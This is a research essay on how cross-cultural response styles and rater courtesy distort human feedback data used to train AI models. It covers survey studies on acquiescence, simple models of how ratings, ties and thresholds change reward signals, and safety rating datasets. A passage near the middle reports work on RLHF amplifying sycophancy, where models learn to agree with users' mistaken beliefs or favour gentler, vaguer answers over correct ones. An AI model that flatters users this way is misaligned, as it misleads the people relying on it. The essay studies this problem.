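Most of the cross-national studies compare response styles with scores that the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede gave countries for individualism, power distance, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. Individualism is high where people are expected to look after themselves and low where they belong to strong, cohesive groups. Power distance is how unequal a society is and how far its less powerful members accept that inequality. Uncertainty avoidance is intolerance of ambiguity, and masculinity is an emphasis on assertiveness and competition over modesty and care.

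If people agree with survey statements to save face, agreement should be more common in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on harmony within the group. It should also rise with power distance, since Brown and Levinson's formula adds politeness as the hearer's power grows. Five large studies bear on this:

- Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 nations. They counted someone as acquiescent for agreeing with both statements in a pair of opposites.
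- Harzing (2022), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises her 2006 study of 26 countries, which measured agreement, disagreement, midpoint responding and both kinds of extreme answer.
- Van Dijk and colleagues used eight questionnaires from the International Social Survey Programme, each covering between 9 and 31 countries. They correlated average response styles with country characteristics and reported the median of the eight correlations.
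- Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They measured acquiescence as a person's average answer to 19 statements on a six-point scale, 9 of them reversed, and extreme responding as the number of 1s and 6s.
- Krautz and Hoffmann (2019), in *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, used data on 236,089 consumers in 30 countries to test a measure of acquiescence meant for short questionnaires.

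The table gives the direction of each result, and effect sizes for the two studies whose figures are easiest to compare. Van Dijk's are correlations across countries, and Smith's are standardised coefficients across cultural groups.

| Study | Acquiescence is higher with | Extreme responding is higher with |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Lower individualism, power distance, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity | Higher power distance and masculinity |
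| Harzing | Higher collectivism, power distance, uncertainty avoidance and extraversion | The same four, for positive extremes |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Lower individualism (−0.55) and affluence (−0.48), higher uncertainty avoidance (0.37) and power distance (0.25) | Higher uncertainty avoidance (0.64), lower well-being (−0.53 to −0.55) |
| Smith and colleagues | Cultures that favour self-interest (0.61), similarity to others (0.58), openness to influence (0.46) and harmony (0.37) | Cultures that favour self-consistency (0.35) and self-interest (0.34) |
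| Krautz and Hoffmann | Higher power distance, especially with high uncertainty avoidance | No result reported |

The link between acquiescence and collectivism is the most consistent result, as the face explanation would lead one to expect. The evidence on extreme responding is much less settled. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) reviews studies including one in which extreme responding rises with individualism, one in which it falls, and one with no consistent relationship.

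### Does deference to power make people agree?

Power distance tests the face explanation more directly, but the studies conflict. Johnson's team found less acquiescence where power distance was high, the opposite of what Brown and Levinson's formula suggests. Harzing, Van Dijk and colleagues, and Krautz and Hoffmann all found more acquiescence there.

Johnson's result is probably the one to discount. According to Smith and colleagues, that team could measure acquiescence in only 10 of its 19 nations. Ten nations provide very little data for separating the effects of four cultural scores that tend to be correlated. However, Johnson's measure is strict, because a person who agrees with two opposite statements is almost certainly not expressing an opinion.

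The evidence on the other side is weaker than its large samples make it look. Krautz and Hoffmann's comparison rests on 30 values for power distance, one per country, however many consumers answered. They call power distance the most important of Hofstede's dimensions for acquiescence, but the correlation of 0.25 that Van Dijk's team found would account for only about 6% of the variation between countries. The results also depend on which cultural scores are used. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that some relationships in Harzing's data changed direction when she replaced Hofstede's scores with another project's.

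Overall, acquiescence probably rises somewhat with power distance. That would be consistent with deference to whoever wrote the questionnaire, but it is not evidence that people rate things leniently.

### Harmony, self-interest and the case of Japan

"Collectivism" covers several things, and Smith and colleagues tried to find out which of them are related to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Of these, harmony is the closest to face. They reasoned that people who want to keep the peace within their group may see agreement as the safer answer, and they found more acquiescence in cultures that favour harmony over self-expression.

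This supports the face explanation, with two complications. First, the effect appeared only between groups. Within a group, people who valued harmony more were not significantly more acquiescent, so if harmony matters, it seems to work through shared norms about how to answer rather than a person's own wish to avoid friction. Second, the strongest cultural predictor was, unexpectedly, an emphasis on self-interest over commitment to others, and it is hard to see why that would make people more considerate.

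Japan is the hardest case for a simple face-saving account to explain. In Harzing's 26 countries, Japanese respondents agreed the least, disagreed the most and chose the middle option the most. They might have been expected to agree more than most, because linguists often use Japanese as their main example of a language in which politeness is unavoidable. The two Japanese groups in Smith's survey also scored below the overall average for acquiescence (3.50 and 3.52, compared with 3.63), about the same as the group from Colorado (3.49).

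Harzing found that people in China and Hong Kong agreed about as much as average, rarely disagreed, and often chose the middle. In Malaysia and India, nearly all of this was reversed. Raters across Asia therefore do not share a single polite style.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Some of what looks like courtesy may be a norm that sensible people avoid extreme positions. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, studied how students in the United States and Hong Kong rated four statements about their own mathematical ability on a four-point scale from "agree a lot" to "disagree a lot". One in five American students used only the two end options, while more than one in ten students in Hong Kong used only the two middle ones.

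The students in Hong Kong avoided both ends of the scale. Only 22% agreed a lot that they usually did well in mathematics, compared with 45% of the Americans, and only 26% disagreed a lot that they were "not good at math", compared with 58%. A rater with this habit would give a terrible answer a 2 instead of a 1, which looks lenient, but would also give an excellent one a 4 instead of a 5.

Modesty may also have played a part. In Hong Kong, 80% of students agreed at least a little that they usually did well in mathematics and 48% agreed that they were not good at it, so at least 27% agreed with both. For the Americans, the minimum was about 11%. Either acquiescence or modesty would produce this overlap. Modesty applies to judgments of oneself, so it should not affect how someone rates a chatbot, while moderation and acquiescence could.

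### Schooling, wealth and confusing questions

Education offers a simpler explanation for agreement. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that, with few exceptions, studies find that people with more schooling acquiesce less and give fewer extreme responses. They also cite experiments in which acquiescence increased with mental load. Someone who is tired or can't quite follow a question may simply agree with it.

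The effects of wealth and education are difficult to separate from those of culture, because individualist countries also tend to be rich and well schooled. In Van Dijk's data, acquiescence had a correlation of −0.55 with individualism, −0.47 with economic development and −0.40 with education. These values are too close together to single out one factor.

Fischer and colleagues found similar patterns when they combined average scores from many published studies into an index of acquiescence for 41 countries. The index was higher where human development was lower (a correlation of −0.55) and where democracy was weaker (as strong as −0.63). They speculate that high scores partly reflect compliance, which would be closer to Dana's fear of a penalty than to Ben's kindness.

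Their index was also higher in countries where an earlier personality survey had been of lower quality (−0.50), with problems such as more missing answers or worse translations. So at least some of the extra agreement may come from questionnaires that people found hard to understand. Paid raters who read long instructions in an unfamiliar style could have the same problem.

### Language and translated labels

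Many raters judge English text and answer in English as a second language. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people who answer in a second language show less acquiescence, less extreme responding and more midpoint responding than people who answer in their own. If a rater gave a bad answer a rating nearer the midpoint for this reason, it would look like softened criticism, even if the rater was only unsure how strong a word such as "terrible" is.

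Language can also change the opinions people express. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) had collaborators in 14 countries give business students a questionnaire in either English or the local language, assigned as randomly as they could. Answers differed significantly between the two versions in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values, 16 of 34 about the ideal job, and 5 of 21 about why students chose a course.

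These figures probably overstate the effect, because Harzing made the comparison only where local-language answers had already differed from British ones, which made a second difference more likely. The questions about courses went through the same selection but gave far fewer differences, so language does seem to have affected the answers about values and jobs. Despite the paper's title, response style is an unlikely cause, because Harzing had adjusted each student's answers to remove it.

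Translating a rating scale can also create differences between countries. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, found that some versions of the International Social Survey Programme labelled the second and fourth points of the scale "agree" and "disagree", while others used the equivalent of "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". In data from more than 40 countries, the "somewhat" versions produced more extreme responding but no more acquiescence, probably because someone who simply agrees will not choose "somewhat agree", and the only stronger option is "strongly agree".

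Van Dijk's figures come from earlier years of the same programme, so differences in labels may explain some of the country differences in extreme responding. A developer that translates "good" and "very good" for raters in several countries could create a similar difference without noticing.

### Local standards and real differences of opinion

People often judge things against what they are used to, which researchers call the reference-group effect. Smith and colleagues tried to reduce it by asking people to compare the statements about themselves with one another instead of comparing themselves with those around them. A rater whose own language chatbots handle badly might sincerely give a clumsy answer a 5 because it is better than anything she has seen. A rater who is used to fluent answers might just as sincerely give it a 3, so their scores can differ without either of them being polite.

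Raters may also disagree about what is bad. Runge and Soellner (2022), in *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports*, asked 116 native German parents and 77 parents of Turkish origin living in Germany to read identical descriptions of a child's behaviour, imagine their own child behaving this way, and rate how problematic it would be on a seven-point scale. The Turkish-origin parents rated aggressive and disobedient behaviour as more problematic than the native German parents did, but not anxiety and low mood.

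A general habit of using high numbers would have raised both kinds of rating. The Turkish-origin parents did show more extreme and socially desirable responding, but neither explained the gap. It disappeared once Runge and Soellner controlled for how much the parents valued obedience, and a separate model gave the same result for collectivism. The samples were small, and a correlation can't prove that values caused the ratings. Still, this is about as close as survey research comes to a safety-rating task, since both groups judged the severity of the same text. The group with more collectivist values rated it more harshly, and the difference apparently reflected the parents' judgment of the text rather than their habits in using rating scales.

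Such raters are in Carla's position. Correcting their scores for response style would remove an opinion that they actually hold.

### Habits that change with the question

Extreme responding is closer to a fixed habit than acquiescence is, so a developer can better predict it in rating data by looking up a country's response style.

Smith's participants also answered 21 questions in a different format, reading short portraits of people, such as someone for whom creativity is important, and marking how similar each was to themselves. Extreme responding was fairly consistent between the two formats, with a correlation of 0.53 among individuals and 0.83 across groups. For acquiescence, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.11, and people in cultures that favoured harmony were no more likely to rate the portraits as similar to themselves. This may partly be because a high average on the portraits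 reflects more than acquiescence. Fischer and colleagues suggest that high ratings across many values can reflect greater motivation.

In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) also found that national differences in response style changed with the question format. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of seven international surveys, six of which gave similar rankings of countries by acquiescence. The seventh, which gave a different ranking, asked people to rate how others in their society behave. That survey may be more relevant to raters than the other six, because raters also judge something other than themselves.

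### How much a rater's country reveals

Rating habits vary much less between countries than between people within a country. In Van Dijk's data, a person's country accounted for an average of 12% of the variation in acquiescence and 11% in extreme responding. The share for acquiescence ranged from 4% for questions about government to 23% for questions about family life. Smith and colleagues put the share for acquiescence at about 25%, but their published group averages and overall spread imply roughly 11%.

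Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which country characteristics such as wealth and corruption explained about 63% of the variance between countries' average levels of acquiescence. That figure is easy to misread because it excludes variation within countries. If country averages make up 12% of all the variation, country characteristics explain less than 8% of the differences among people.

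Fischer and colleagues also found a small effect, using a different method. If people in some countries agree with everything, those countries should score high on scales that have little to do with one another, such as anxiety and self-esteem. Across 18 measures, the average correlation was 0.096, with a margin of error from 0.046 to 0.146. They describe the effect as "small, but systematic". This estimate could be slightly too high, because several of the scales measured related things, such as fairness at work and commitment to an employer.

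A small systematic effect can still matter in a large dataset. Averaging 10,000 scores nearly eliminates random errors of a whole point, but it doesn't reduce a quarter-point shift that all the scores share.

It does not follow that anyone can infer a rater's habits from her passport. Fischer and colleagues warn that their results carry no information about individuals, and even groups within one country can be far apart. In Smith's survey, rural Peruvians gave an average of 6.9 extreme answers out of 19, and urban Peruvians gave 1.7. Average acquiescence was 3.46 in the urban British group, 3.73 among Christians in the Philippines and 4.03 among Muslims there, so the two Philippine groups differed from each other slightly more than the Christian group differed from the British one. (These were convenience samples, some with fewer than 100 people, so the exact figures may not hold for the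 wider populations.)

The overlap between individuals is even larger. If acquiescence follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a random person from the urban British group would be more acquiescent than a random Philippine Christian about one time in three.

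## How a softened rating changes the training signal

Differences in rating habits between countries are small on average, but training can cancel a small error or enlarge it, depending mostly on whether a rater softens her judgment of both answers equally. If she does, the error usually disappears when the developer compares the two ratings. If she is kinder to one type of answer, the reward model learns to score that type higher, and forcing her to choose between the answers doesn't help.

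No known study has measured these effects for face-saving, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrations unless a named study supplied them.

### A simple model of a reported score

The earlier formula added courtesy, *c*, to the rater's private judgment, *v*, but left open how *c* changes with the quality of the answer. Research on peer review offers a way to fill this in, because reviewers also score things on personal scales. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022), for example, simulates reviewers who each multiply a paper's true quality by one personal number and add another. With random noise and the limits of a seven-point scale, the model becomes

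$$s = b + k\,v + e \qquad \text{(cut off at 1 and 7)}$$

Here *b* is the rater's offset, *k* is her stretch factor, and *e* is noise from things like inattention. When *k* is below 1, she uses a narrower range of scores than her opinions warrant.

Ben gave a 5 to an answer that he thought deserved a 3. At least two versions of the model fit that score:

| Ben's private judgment | He adds 2 to everything (*b* = 2, *k* = 1) | He raises poor answers more (*b* = 3.5, *k* = 0.5) |
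|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 (cut off from 9) | 7 |

Ide's account of politeness would predict the pattern in the middle column, and Brown and Levinson's would predict the one in the right-hand column. Nobody could tell from a single score which pattern Ben was following.

Wang and Shah (2018) argue in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that real scoring habits are often far more complicated than a straight line. On a scale from 0 to 1, one reviewer's 0.2 might mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9.

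### When one rater scores both answers

Suppose Ben thinks answer A deserves a 4 and answer B a 3, but he adds 2 to both and records a 6 and a 5. A still wins by a point, so a developer who turns the scores into a preference pair gets the same pair a frank rater would have supplied.

The offset stops cancelling near the top of the scale. If Ben thinks two answers deserve a 5 and a 6 on a scale that ends at 7, adding 2 turns both into 7s. A low stretch factor can also hide a difference. With a factor of 0.5, a one-point gap shrinks to half a point and may vanish when he rounds to a whole number.

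Refusing to use low scores does more damage. Suppose a rater feels that anything below 4 is rude, so she records a 4 whenever she thinks an answer deserves less. Answers that deserve a 2 and a 4 now tie, while answers that deserve a 5 and a 7 keep their scores. If true scores were spread evenly from 1 to 7, the share of tied pairs would rise from 14% to 39%, and all the new ties would be between answers that deserve a 4 or less. Comparing each of them with a good answer would not recover the difference, since both would score two points below an answer rated 6. The developer would learn nothing about which bad answers are worst, a serious loss if the model still answers badly most of the time.

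Real scores bunch together, mostly at the top. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the scores were above 4, and many were 7s. People also compared pairs of the same answers directly, with "equal" as an option. Of 500 pairs, 40.8% tied on their scores but only 30.9% tied in the direct comparison. About two thirds of the pairs with tied scores had a winner in the direct comparison.

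This looks like information that the scores had lost, but part of it must be inconsistency, because more than half of the pairs that people called equal in the direct comparison had received different scores. The bunching is not good evidence of courtesy either. Bansal and colleagues took the high scores to mean that the answers were good, and scores also bunch when the judge is a language model, which has no reason to worry about offending anyone. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale and often tied.

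### When different raters score different answers

A rater's offset cancels out when the same rater scores both answers in a comparison, but not when a different rater scores each one. Suppose a lenient rater who adds 1.5 to every score rates an answer that deserves a 4, and a frank rater rates an answer that deserves a 5. The scores are 5.5 and 5, so the worse answer ranks higher. If raters' offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, two answers that differ by one point in quality will be ranked in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

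Wang and Shah studied an extreme version, in which two reviewers each score one of two items and nobody knows anything about either reviewer's habits. They proved that no fixed rule, including "pick the item with the higher score", is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. More surprisingly, they proved that a rule with some randomness in it can be. One such rule picks the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the difference between the scores, *d*:

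$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1+d}\right)$$

If the lenient rater gets the worse answer, the scores are 5.5 and 5, and this rule picks the better answer only a third of the time. If she gets the better one, the scores are 6.5 and 4, and it succeeds 86% of the time. With raters assigned at random, it succeeds about 60% of the time overall, compared with 50% for always trusting the higher score. Scores from strangers therefore carry some information even in the worst case, but a developer would usually do better to show both answers to the same rater. (Statistical corrections can also estimate each rater's offset, provided that raters' items overlap enough.)

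Offsets do less harm when they affect every answer to a prompt. If lenient raters judge all the answers in Tagalog and strict raters judge all the answers in German, the Tagalog answers will look better than they are. But the final stage of training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so the main risk is that the developer will misjudge which language needs more work.

### Thumbs up without a second answer

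Thumbs-up data usually come from different users judging different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes records that each contain a prompt, one answer and one label, with no second answer to the same prompt. A reward model trained on these records could still rank several answers to the same prompt, so the data can be useful even though they mix lenient and strict users.

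Users can also be polite by saying nothing. Suppose 10% of satisfied users press thumbs up, but only 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down. An answer that satisfies 60% of users would get 75% positive labels, and one that satisfies 40% would get 57%. Both figures are too high, but a reward model with the usual logistic formula fits the difference in log-odds, which is 0.81 whether or not dissatisfied users respond less often. Reluctance to complain therefore also cancels out if it is uniform.

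The bias from withheld complaints no longer cancels out when users are more reluctant to complain about some answers than others. Suppose a warm answer and a curt one each satisfy 60% of users, and dissatisfied users withhold half of their complaints about the warm answer but none about the curt one. Then 75% of the warm answer's labels are positive, compared with 60% of the curt one's, which gives the warm answer a reward advantage of 0.69 even though both satisfied the same share of users.

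The same thing could happen even if no users stayed silent, if polite users approve more readily and the chatbot answers them more warmly. A reward model's input includes the user's message, so it might attribute the approval to the user's politeness instead of the answer's warmth. But if polite messages and warm answers nearly always occur together, the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

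### Harm labels and fixed thresholds

Some rating tasks require a yes or a no. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback methods, describes work in which people judged whether a system's answers broke a set of rules. In such tasks, softening every judgment by the same amount can change the labels even if one rater judges everything, because the threshold for a violation stays fixed.

Suppose 1,000 answers have true severities from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as harmful at 4 or above. There are 100 answers at severity 4, 60 at 5, 30 at 6 and 10 at 7, so 200 should be labeled harmful. If raters understate severity by one point, only the 100 answers at 5 or above still get the label. Half of the harmful labels disappear even though the raters would have ranked every answer correctly. The missing labels all belong to borderline cases, where examples help a safety classifier most.

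No known study measures how lenient raters are at such a threshold. Raters could also be too severe, since the Turkish-origin parents in Runge and Soellner's study judged disobedience more severely than the native German parents did.

### When raters avoid choosing

Forced choice removes a rater's offset, but she can still avoid criticising either answer by clicking at random. Suppose answer A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, so frank raters would pick A 88% of the time. If raters evade 30% of their choices in this way, the share that goes to A is

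$$0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$$

A reward model fitted to 77% agreement sets the reward gap at about 1.2 instead of 2. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin than it should.

How much the gap shrinks depends on which choices raters evade. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse raters who see some pairs, mostly close ones, as tied and pick at random when the form doesn't allow a tie. The right-hand column below applies their formula to raters who see equally good answers as tied half the time.

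| True reward gap | Fitted gap if raters evade 30% of all choices | Fitted gap if raters evade mostly close choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 4.50 |

When raters evade only close choices, the gap shrinks by at most 0.51 with these settings, so the reward model still scores a terrible answer much lower than a good one. When they evade any choice, even the worst possible answer wins 15% of the time, and the fitted gap can't exceed 1.73. Courtesy could plausibly cause the second pattern, or something worse, if raters find it hardest to reject an obviously bad answer. Few human datasets include ties, so Liu and colleagues had to use language models to label the ties in their experiment, and it is not clear which pattern real raters follow.

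A developer can partly make up for random evasion by collecting more comparisons. If raters evade 30% of choices, the developer needs roughly twice as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is better. More data would not correct the proportions, though. In the middle column, an answer worse by 5 looks only about two and a half times as bad as one worse by 1.

### A pull toward the gentler answer

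A consistent preference for kindness can reverse the order of two answers, which random evasion never does. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and a blunt correction deserves a reward 0.5 higher than a gentler, vaguer answer. Frank raters would choose the blunt answer 62% of the time. If courtesy leads raters to favor the gentle answer by an extra 0.8, the difference becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and they choose the blunt answer only 43% of the time. The reward model then gives the gentle answer the higher reward.

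Forced choice doesn't remove this error, because courtesy favors the gentle answer rather than shifting both ratings equally. The reward model also learns the same thing whether the raters were like Ben, who would privately have preferred the blunt answer, or like Carla, who sincerely prefers the gentle one.

Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Under the standard objective, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

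$$e^{\,\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where Δ*r* is the reward gap and *λ* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and *λ* is 0.1, a gap of 0.3 gives odds of about 20 to 1. The trained model would give the gentle answer 95% of the time, although only 57% of raters chose it. Something similar has happened with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

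In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a closely related bias toward answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They suggest, but did not test, that raters may favour such answers because they feel supportive or "face-saving". Their analysis shows that the reward model's overall preference for agreement depends on the average log-odds across pairs, which is different from how often raters prefer the agreeing answer.

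Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth pair where it is dangerously wrong. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −3.9 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.2, and correcting earns a higher average reward than agreeing. Raters who are kind about small mistakes but frank about serious ones might therefore do little damage. This result assumes unlimited data and only light optimisation against the reward. Under heavier optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards could still dominate.

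### Why more raters may not help

Developers often collect several judgments of each answer and combine them. Averaging *n* scores reduces independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, but leaves a shared bias, *B*, untouched:

$$\text{mean squared error} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If every rater inflates scores by 0.8 points out of courtesy, and individual ratings also vary randomly by about 1.5 points, the typical error in the average rating is 1.7 points with one rater, 0.94 with nine and 0.81 with a hundred. With a hundred raters, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the shared courtesy.

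Majority voting can make matters worse by making the developer more confident in the wrong answer. In the example of the blunt correction, a single rater picks the better answer 43% of the time. A majority vote among three raters picks it 39% of the time, and a vote among 101 raters picks it about 7% of the time.

A bias can distort preference data even if only some raters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction *f* of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain shifts their choices by *δ*, the overall preference shifts by *fδ*. In one of their illustrations, a shift of 15 percentage points in 20% of judgments moves the overall preference from 50% to 53% and creates a reward gap of about 0.12, regardless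 of how many raters the developer hires.

This is a hypothesis, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they have no data showing that strain changed anyone's preferences between answers. The same arithmetic applies to courtesy, but it is equally uncertain whether enough raters share a courteous habit. In the example of the blunt correction, about 62% of raters would have to feel pulled toward the gentle answer before it came out ahead.

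Correlation among raters causes a different problem from a shared shift. If raters in the same office tend to err together, each additional rater adds less information. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters are only about as informative as 48 independent ones. The developer would know less precisely what raters prefer, but correlation alone would not push the result toward gentler answers.

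### Ratings and choices in the same survey

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. For each pair, people had to choose the proposal they preferred and rate both from 1 to 7.

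Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, but the ratings and the forced choices both showed a preference for safety over innovation, and countries ranked similarly on the strength of that preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think the higher Chinese ratings probably reflect response style, and they rely mainly on the choices because a choice removes its effect. This is the best real example of a rating offset that cancels because the same person judged both options.

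The choices do not prove that the offset was only a habit, because Chinese respondents may have liked all the proposals more, and the choices would have removed that difference too. In a separate question, they agreed more strongly than any other group that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7 compared with 5.28 overall, although a habit of rating high could also have raised that figure.

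The choices also cannot rule out a bias toward one option. Chinese respondents showed the strongest preference for rules written by governments rather than firms. If some of them thought this was the expected answer, they could have given it in both their ratings and their choices. There is no evidence that they did, but the two would agree even if they had.

The survey also suggests how careless choices behave. People picked the first proposal listed 55.8% of the time, as would happen if about 12% of choices went to the first proposal regardless of its content and the rest split evenly. This favoured no particular policy, because the survey assigned features equally to the two positions. About 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, and their preferences were slightly stronger than the whole sample's. That fits the earlier example of random evasion, in which careless choices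 shrink a preference without reversing it.

These respondents were judging policy proposals rather than a chatbot's answers, and the proposals had no author to offend. The survey therefore supports using forced choice to reduce the effect of differences in how people use a rating scale, but it did not test whether forced choice makes polite raters more candid.

### What discarding ties and disagreements does

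Developers often clean preference data before training, which can add to the distortion. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" pairs because the usual training formula needs a winner. Developers also have reason to drop pairs that are merely close, since *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that models learned less from pairs with a small reward difference than from pairs with a large one.

A tie is sometimes evidence against a bias, so discarding ties can make the bias look stronger than it is. Suppose raters compare a gentle answer with an equally accurate blunt one in each of 100 pairs. They call 60 pairs equal, prefer the gentle answer in 30 and the blunt one in 10. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each side, the gentle answers win 60% of the time and gain a reward advantage of 0.41. If the developer discards the ties, the gentle answers win 30 of the remaining 40 pairs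 and the advantage rises to 1.10, because the 60 judgments that gentleness made no difference are no longer counted.

Experiments with artificial ties support keeping ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain that even with unlimited data, a model can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature if preferred answers tend to have that feature in the kind of data the developer collects. They took a preferred answer, changed an irrelevant feature while keeping the substance roughly the same, and trained the model to treat the two versions as equal. Adding these ties reduced the model's reliance on the feature, though ties between answers it already scored equally taught it nothing.

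*Reward Lightning*, a 2026 paper on video generation, reports the related problem that standard reward models often assign large reward differences to pairs that people consider tied. In *RENEW* (2026), by contrast, keeping or dropping ties made little consistent difference in three puzzle environments. Its judge was a program that declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally accurate. Such ties contain no information about a bias like courtesy, so this result is weak evidence about human raters.

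Discarding disagreements can have a similar effect. Suppose two courteous raters and one frank rater judge every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The raters all choose the gentle answer when it is also more accurate, so the developer keeps that pair, but they split when the blunt answer is somewhat more accurate, so the developer drops it. In the remaining pairs, the more accurate answer is also the gentler one, except where the blunt answer is so much better that even the courteous raters choose it. Without those exceptions, the reward model cannot learn from the data whether to reward accuracy or gentleness.

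Reward models may also be less reliable on the kinds of answers that such filtering removes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that reward models and AI judges match human scores less closely where raters disagree, and suggests this is because developers train them mainly on examples where people agree.

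## What rater disagreement in safety and preference datasets shows

In the examples above, each rater's private opinion was known, but a real dataset holds only the scores. Researchers can still compare groups of raters who judged the same material. If people in one country soften criticism of a chatbot more than people in another, they should call fewer of its answers unsafe. Groups do differ in the published datasets, but nobody has traced a difference to face-saving, and several findings are hard to reconcile with it. Many of the papers report only how much raters disagreed, not which raters were more lenient.

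### Chatbot conversations judged in India and the United States

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked 52 people in India and 44 in the United States to judge chatbot replies from 990 conversations. For each reply, raters answered 24 questions about problems such as misinformation or unfair bias, choosing "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Forty people judged each conversation, instead of the usual three to five.

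Indian raters disagreed with one another more than American raters did. The average distance between two raters' answers was 0.064 in India and 0.030 in the United States. On average, a pair of Indians differed on a little over two answers in 24, and a pair of Americans on about one. A few people accounted for some of the gap, since the distance was largest (0.123) among the men in a recruitment pool with only 12 Indian raters. But the larger pool also had a gap, with 0.045 for Indians and 0.018 for Americans.

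The paper does not report which country's raters were more lenient. Still, if all the Indian raters had shared a habit of calling replies safe, their answers would have been more alike. Politeness that varied a lot from person to person could explain the extra disagreement, but so could unclear questions or real differences of opinion. Raters were also inconsistent with their own earlier answers. When Aroyo and colleagues repeated the experiment four months later, 11 of the 19 people who took part both times changed at least ten of their answers, and one changed 3,199.

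The same group released these ratings along with a second set, in which the disagreement runs mostly in one direction. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In-house safety experts judged the same conversations. In 30% of them, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

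Leniency would produce this result, but there are other explanations. The experts wrote the raters' guidelines, which covered things an ordinary person might not consider unsafe, such as promoting a brand. Majority voting also hides minority concerns, since a reply that 45% of raters call unsafe is still labeled "safe". All these raters lived in the United States, so the result can't show whether leniency varies with culture.

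The quality checks could also have removed some very polite raters. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, and one warning sign was giving every conversation the same label. A rater too polite to call any reply unsafe would have failed that check.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international comparison, with 4,309 raters in 21 countries and at least 500 in each of eight regions. Each person rated 40 human-written English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive".

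*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which analyses the same participants, reports regional averages between 0.80 and 1.19 on a scale that starts at 0. The average was highest in the Arab region and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", the paper's name for China and culturally related countries. China's own average was below 0.6.

Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, had the same average as the Sinosphere, so the Chinese figure may not reflect reluctance to criticise, even though it looks that way. Concern for face could also push these ratings in either direction. A courteous rater might avoid calling a comment offensive because doing so criticises its author, but a rater who cares a lot about face might judge an insulting comment more harshly because it attacks someone else's face.

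The differences between countries were also small. Country accounted for 2.9% of the variation in ratings, region for another 0.7%, and differences between individual raters for 39.5%. Part of the regional difference was associated with moral values, specifically how much people cared about preventing harm and about purity. This association fits Carla, who gives the score she believes in, better than it fits Ben.

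Which regions agreed with each other also varied by comment. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Sinosphere did not. A general habit of softening criticism would not explain why North America and Western Europe disagreed.

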